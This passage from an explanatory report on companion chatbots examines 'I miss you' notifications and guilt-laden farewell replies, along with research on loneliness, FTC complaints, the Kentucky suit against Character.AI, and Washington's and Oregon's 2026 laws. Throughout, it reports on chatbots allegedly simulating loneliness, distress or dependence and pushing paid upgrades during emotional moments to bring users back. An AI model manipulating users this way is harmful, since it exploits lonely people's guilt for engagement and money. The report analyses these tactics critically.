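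The trial should analyse new and long-standing users separately, because new ones may lose interest. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned some people to a companion chatbot and others to word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 of the 65 chatbot users who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, while 40 of the 65 game players said they had kept playing.

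### Companions and loneliness

A manipulative message can still lead to a conversation that helps the user. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), which De Freitas and his two co-authors wrote with Stefano Puntoni, reports an experiment in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as interacting with another person. App reviews were consistent with this, though they can show only a correlation. The authors attribute the relief largely to users feeling heard.

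The trial by Kirk and colleagues was less encouraging, since four weeks of regular use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health. Both results could be right if a chat eases loneliness only briefly. A lonely person who answers an "I miss you" message out of guilt might then feel better that night but be no better off by the end of the month.

The benefits of companion chatbots don't seem to depend on emotional appeals. De Freitas told Karpas that developers could, in theory, keep the chatbots' good effects without the bad ones. Flourish made no such appeals in any of the 200 farewells audited, but the audit didn't measure whether its users were less lonely.

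## Complaints, lawsuits and laws

On 28 January 2025, three US advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Luka, the maker of Replika. Encode said the complaint was based on the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices. The FTC doesn't have to act on such a complaint, and filing one doesn't prove anything about the company.

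The groups accuse Luka of misrepresenting research in its advertising, making health claims without evidence and running testimonials from people who don't exist. They also object to Replika's design. In *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, a summary of the filing, the Tech Justice Law Project alleges that the app's human-like features make users emotionally dependent and harm their mental health, finances and social lives. Chow (2025), in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*, describes two of the sales techniques at issue. A bot sends a blurred "romantic" picture, and a user who taps on it gets an offer to buy the premium version. Bots also allegedly bring up the premium version during emotionally or sexually charged moments in a conversation.

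Neither the summary nor Chow's article mentions messages to absent users. The closest is a remark to Chow by Sam Hiner, executive director of the Young People's Alliance, that Replika's bots were "love-bombing" people with intimate messages early on to get them hooked. The "I miss you" that Claire Boine received just after downloading the app would be a good example.

Luka didn't respond to Chow's questions. In 2024 its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, answered some earlier criticisms by saying that nobody can account for everything people say in a chat. That defence is reasonable for open conversation but weaker for notifications, because the company decides whether to send them and can check the text first.

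### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC does not appear to have taken any public action against Luka since then. In September 2025 it opened a broader inquiry into seven other companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) welcomed the inquiry. The FTC can compel companies to answer its questions in a study like this, but its orders don't accuse them of breaking the law.

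The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) covers unprompted messages. It says a chatbot's "output" includes anything the chatbot sends through another channel "to bring the user back to the platform", so a push notification or an email would count. Companies must describe the features that make people chat more often or for longer, and explain any link they have drawn between engagement and revenue.

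The seven companies must also give the FTC their research on what affects how often and how long users chat, including A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions to different groups of users. If any of them has compared an affectionate notification with a neutral one, the FTC should have the results. The public may never see the details, because the FTC reports confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form.

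### Complaints about Character.AI

Two later complaints about Character.AI add very little about notifications. In the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), 22 groups asked state and federal authorities to investigate Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio over chatbots that pose as licensed therapists. None of the four violations they list concerns messages that bring users back.

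*Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a lawsuit the Kentucky Attorney General filed on 8 January 2026, has one relevant passage, on a reporter who wrote in January 2025 about a marketing email the company had sent her. The state cites this as an example of something that effective safety controls would have prevented. The rest of the paragraph is redacted, so the public can't tell what was wrong with the email or whether it was written in a character's voice.

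The suit is mainly about other alleged harms to children, including sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. These allegations don't show that Character.AI's notifications broke any law.

### Deception or unfairness

The FTC has previously challenged messages that draw people back to an app, but in cases where users allegedly misunderstood who was contacting them. In 2019 it sued Match Group over emails telling non-paying members of Match.com that someone was interested in them. According to the FTC, many of these contacts came from accounts the company had already flagged as probable scammers, and people bought subscriptions to find out who had written.

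In September 2025 the US government, acting on a referral from the FTC, sued the maker of Sendit, a messaging app for children and young teenagers. It accused the company of sending users provocative messages that seemed to come from people they knew, and of selling subscriptions that falsely promised to reveal the senders.

In both cases the alleged deception was about another person's interest. Someone who gets "I miss you" from a companion usually knows that software sent it, so she is not misled in the same way. A deception claim needs a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A companion's message might still qualify if it promised a photo that didn't exist or said the chatbot was a real person. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's chatbots told users they were real people, and argues that children are especially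 likely to believe this.

In the Match case, a federal judge dismissed the claim about the emails in 2022 under Section 230, which generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. The permanent order that Match accepted in 2025 settled the remaining claims, about a subscription guarantee, billing disputes and cancellation. The case is therefore a weaker precedent for policing re-engagement messages than it first appears.

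Companion companies would find it harder to use Section 230 as a defense, since their own systems write the messages. The Kentucky Attorney General makes this argument about Character.AI's chats. The argument is less straightforward when a user wrote the character's description, though the company still runs the model and sends the alert.

An unfairness claim may suit these messages better, because it doesn't require anyone to have been fooled. The FTC must instead show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Each of these would be contested:

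- **Injury.** The FTC's own policy is that emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Guilt about a neglected chatbot probably isn't enough, but money spent as a result might be.
- **Avoidability.** Replika can point out that users can turn its notifications off. Linky, with its scattered notification settings, would have a harder time.
- **Benefits.** Some users like hearing from their companion. A company would presumably say so, although this is a better defence of check-ins in general than of ones that use guilt.

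The lack of evidence about notifications would weaken an FTC case over these messages. De Freitas and colleagues showed that emotional appeals can keep users in a chat longer when they try to say goodbye, but the FTC would need to show how messages affect people who have already left.

The agency's leadership may also be reluctant. As Chow noted, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued in a 2024 dissent about targeted advertising that regulators should avoid "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". He has since opened the inquiry into companion chatbots, so he evidently has some concerns, at least about children.

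### Washington's HB 2225

A Washington State law deals with the practice more directly. The governor signed House Bill 2225 on 24 March 2026, according to the law firm Hunton (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

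Replika clearly fits this definition. A general assistant such as ChatGPT might too, if it remembers its users and they form relationships with it, as some of Chen and Hiniker's participants did. The law exempts some customer-service bots, video-game characters, voice assistants and educational tools.

The rules on manipulation apply only if the operator knows that the user is under 18, or if the chatbot is directed to minors. The operator must then take reasonable measures to prohibit "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship. The law gives eight examples, and three of them matter here:

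- reminding or prompting the user "to return for emotional support or companionship"
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment after the user indicates a wish to end a conversation, spend less time on the app or delete the account
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return frequently

Suppose a companion app sends "I miss you, come and talk" to a 15-year-old who hasn't opened it for two days. If she gave her real age when she signed up, the operator knows she is a minor. The message asks her to come back for companionship, so it matches the first example almost word for word. Sending it every day may also suggest that she needs to return frequently.

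The loneliness example is a worse fit, even though "I miss you" is a claim of loneliness. The example covers only feelings that the chatbot simulates because the user has indicated that she wants to leave or cut back, and this girl just stopped opening the app. If she had typed "gtg" and received the message a minute later, the example would apply. If the message had arrived two days after her goodbye, her lawyer could argue that the goodbye triggered it, and the company could reply that it was sent by a timer.

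A law that copied only the loneliness example would cover farewell replies that express distress, but not most "I miss you" notifications. It also would not cover the most effective farewell reply in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, a promise of one more thing to say, because it expresses no distress. Washington's example about discouraging breaks might cover that reply.

If the app sends the same message to a 30-year-old and the chatbot isn't directed to minors, none of the law's rules on manipulation apply, even if it sends the message every night. The company must still have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial at the start of an interaction and every three hours while it continues. It is unclear whether a notification counts as the start of an interaction and needs its own disclosure.

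The girl's case also becomes less certain if she gave a false birth date, because the operator may not know she is a minor unless it has other evidence of her age. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI relied entirely on users' declared ages until late 2025, when the company announced that it would stop offering open-ended chats to under-18s. On an app with such a policy, the minors most likely to receive these messages are those who pass as adults.

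The law requires operators only to take reasonable measures, so a prohibited message doesn't automatically put them in breach. An operator that had turned off check-ins for minors but sent one because of a software fault would have a decent defence, unlike an operator that had scheduled them deliberately.

Violations count as unfair or deceptive acts under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, so both the state attorney general and private individuals can sue. The law sets no fixed sum, but a court can award actual damages and sometimes triple them, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Private plaintiffs must show an injury to their business or property, so a teenager who felt guilty but spent nothing would probably have no claim of her own, which leaves many cases to the attorney general.

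### Oregon and other jurisdictions

Oregon's law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but it treats unprompted messages differently. Under the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026), a system counts as a companion only if it simulates a relationship by remembering the user, keeping up a personal dialogue and asking unprompted questions about emotional topics. An app that never asked such questions might not be covered by the law. That gives companies a reason to drop some check-ins, though they would also have to stop the chatbot from raising emotional subjects during a chat.

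The law doesn't list prompting a minor to return as a prohibited technique. Its closest rule requires companies to take reasonable measures against statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they are talking to a human, including statements that "simulate emotional dependence on the user". "I miss you" arguably simulates dependence, but a company could argue that nobody would mistake a notification from a well-known chatbot app for a human message.

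Law firms summarise this rule differently. Morgan Lewis presents simulated dependence as something operators must prevent in its own right, whereas Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) ties it to users mistaking the chatbot for a person. The rule would cover many affectionate notifications under the first reading, but perhaps very few under the second.

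Oregon also restricts rewards or affirmations meant to maximise the time a minor spends with the companion. This could apply to a stream of loving messages, and possibly to the in-app currency that Linky and Paradot offer users for turning on notifications. The table shows how the two states would treat "I miss you, come and talk" when the user is a minor.

| | Washington | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
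| When the rules apply | The operator knows the user is a minor, or the chatbot is directed to minors | The operator knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor |
| Prompting a return | Listed as a manipulative technique | Not listed |
| Simulated loneliness | Covered after the user signals a wish to leave or cut back | Covered in the same situation |
| Simulated dependence | Listed only for outputs that make the user dependent | Covered, perhaps only if it makes the chatbot seem human |
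| Private damages | Actual damages, which a court may triple | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

Oregon's fixed damages could make losing a lawsuit more expensive for a company there than in Washington. Someone suing in Oregon must show a loss of money or property or another "injury in fact", which may be easier than meeting Washington's test. Morgan Lewis points out that the Oregon law doesn't define a "violation". If a court counted every message as a separate violation, a month of daily notifications to one teenager could cost the company $30,000.

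California's companion chatbot law has been in force since January 2026, but it has no comparable limits on manipulative engagement, according to Morgan Lewis. New York's law mentions unprompted emotional questions in its definition of a companion but doesn't prohibit them.

The European Union's AI Act could apply to some of these messages, including those sent to adults. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies only if the technique also appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision. A single "I miss you" is unlikely to meet that standard, but a campaign of messages that pushed a vulnerable user into ruinous spending would be more likely to.

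### Objections to the laws

Washington's list is fairly specific about messages that ask a minor to return, but the surrounding terms are vague. A company has to decide when a prompt is for "companionship" and when it is an ordinary reminder. "Your chat is here when you want it" has no stated emotional purpose, but it advertises a companion. "How did the interview go?" is a kind question that also invites the user back. A cautious company might stop sending both to minors, including those who would have liked them.

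The laws may also push companies to check every user's age. Oregon's law creates more pressure to do this than Washington's, because an operator in Oregon can be liable if it had reason to believe that a user was a minor. Washington's law requires actual knowledge unless the chatbot is directed to minors, so it could instead reward companies for not asking users their age.

Age checks pose a particular privacy risk here because they may require users to give an identity document or a face scan to a company that already stores their intimate conversations. Users can't be sure who will hold that information later. Harrison Dupré reported that Character.AI put its user data up for sale after filing for bankruptcy in October 2026. A company can avoid this problem for notifications by turning them off unless it has good reason to think the user is an adult, or by no longer sending "I miss you"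 messages to anyone.

The opposite complaint is that the laws protect too few people. Chen and Hiniker's participants were all adults when their relationships began, including the woman who received jealous notifications from Character.AI. Washington's rules on manipulation would have covered her only if the chatbot was directed to minors, and Oregon's only if the operator had reason to think she was under 18. Adults can feel guilty about ignoring a companion for the same reasons teenagers can, and they usually have more money to spend on one.

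Adults can generally decide for themselves whether they want an affectionate chatbot, and a ban on prompting them to return would also stop messages that some of them enjoy. In the United States, a broad restriction on what chatbots may write to adults would invite a First Amendment challenge. These points count against applying Washington's list to everyone unchanged, but they are much weaker objections to requiring that adults opt in, or that an app stop messaging someone who doesn't answer, as Meta reportedly did in Project Omni.
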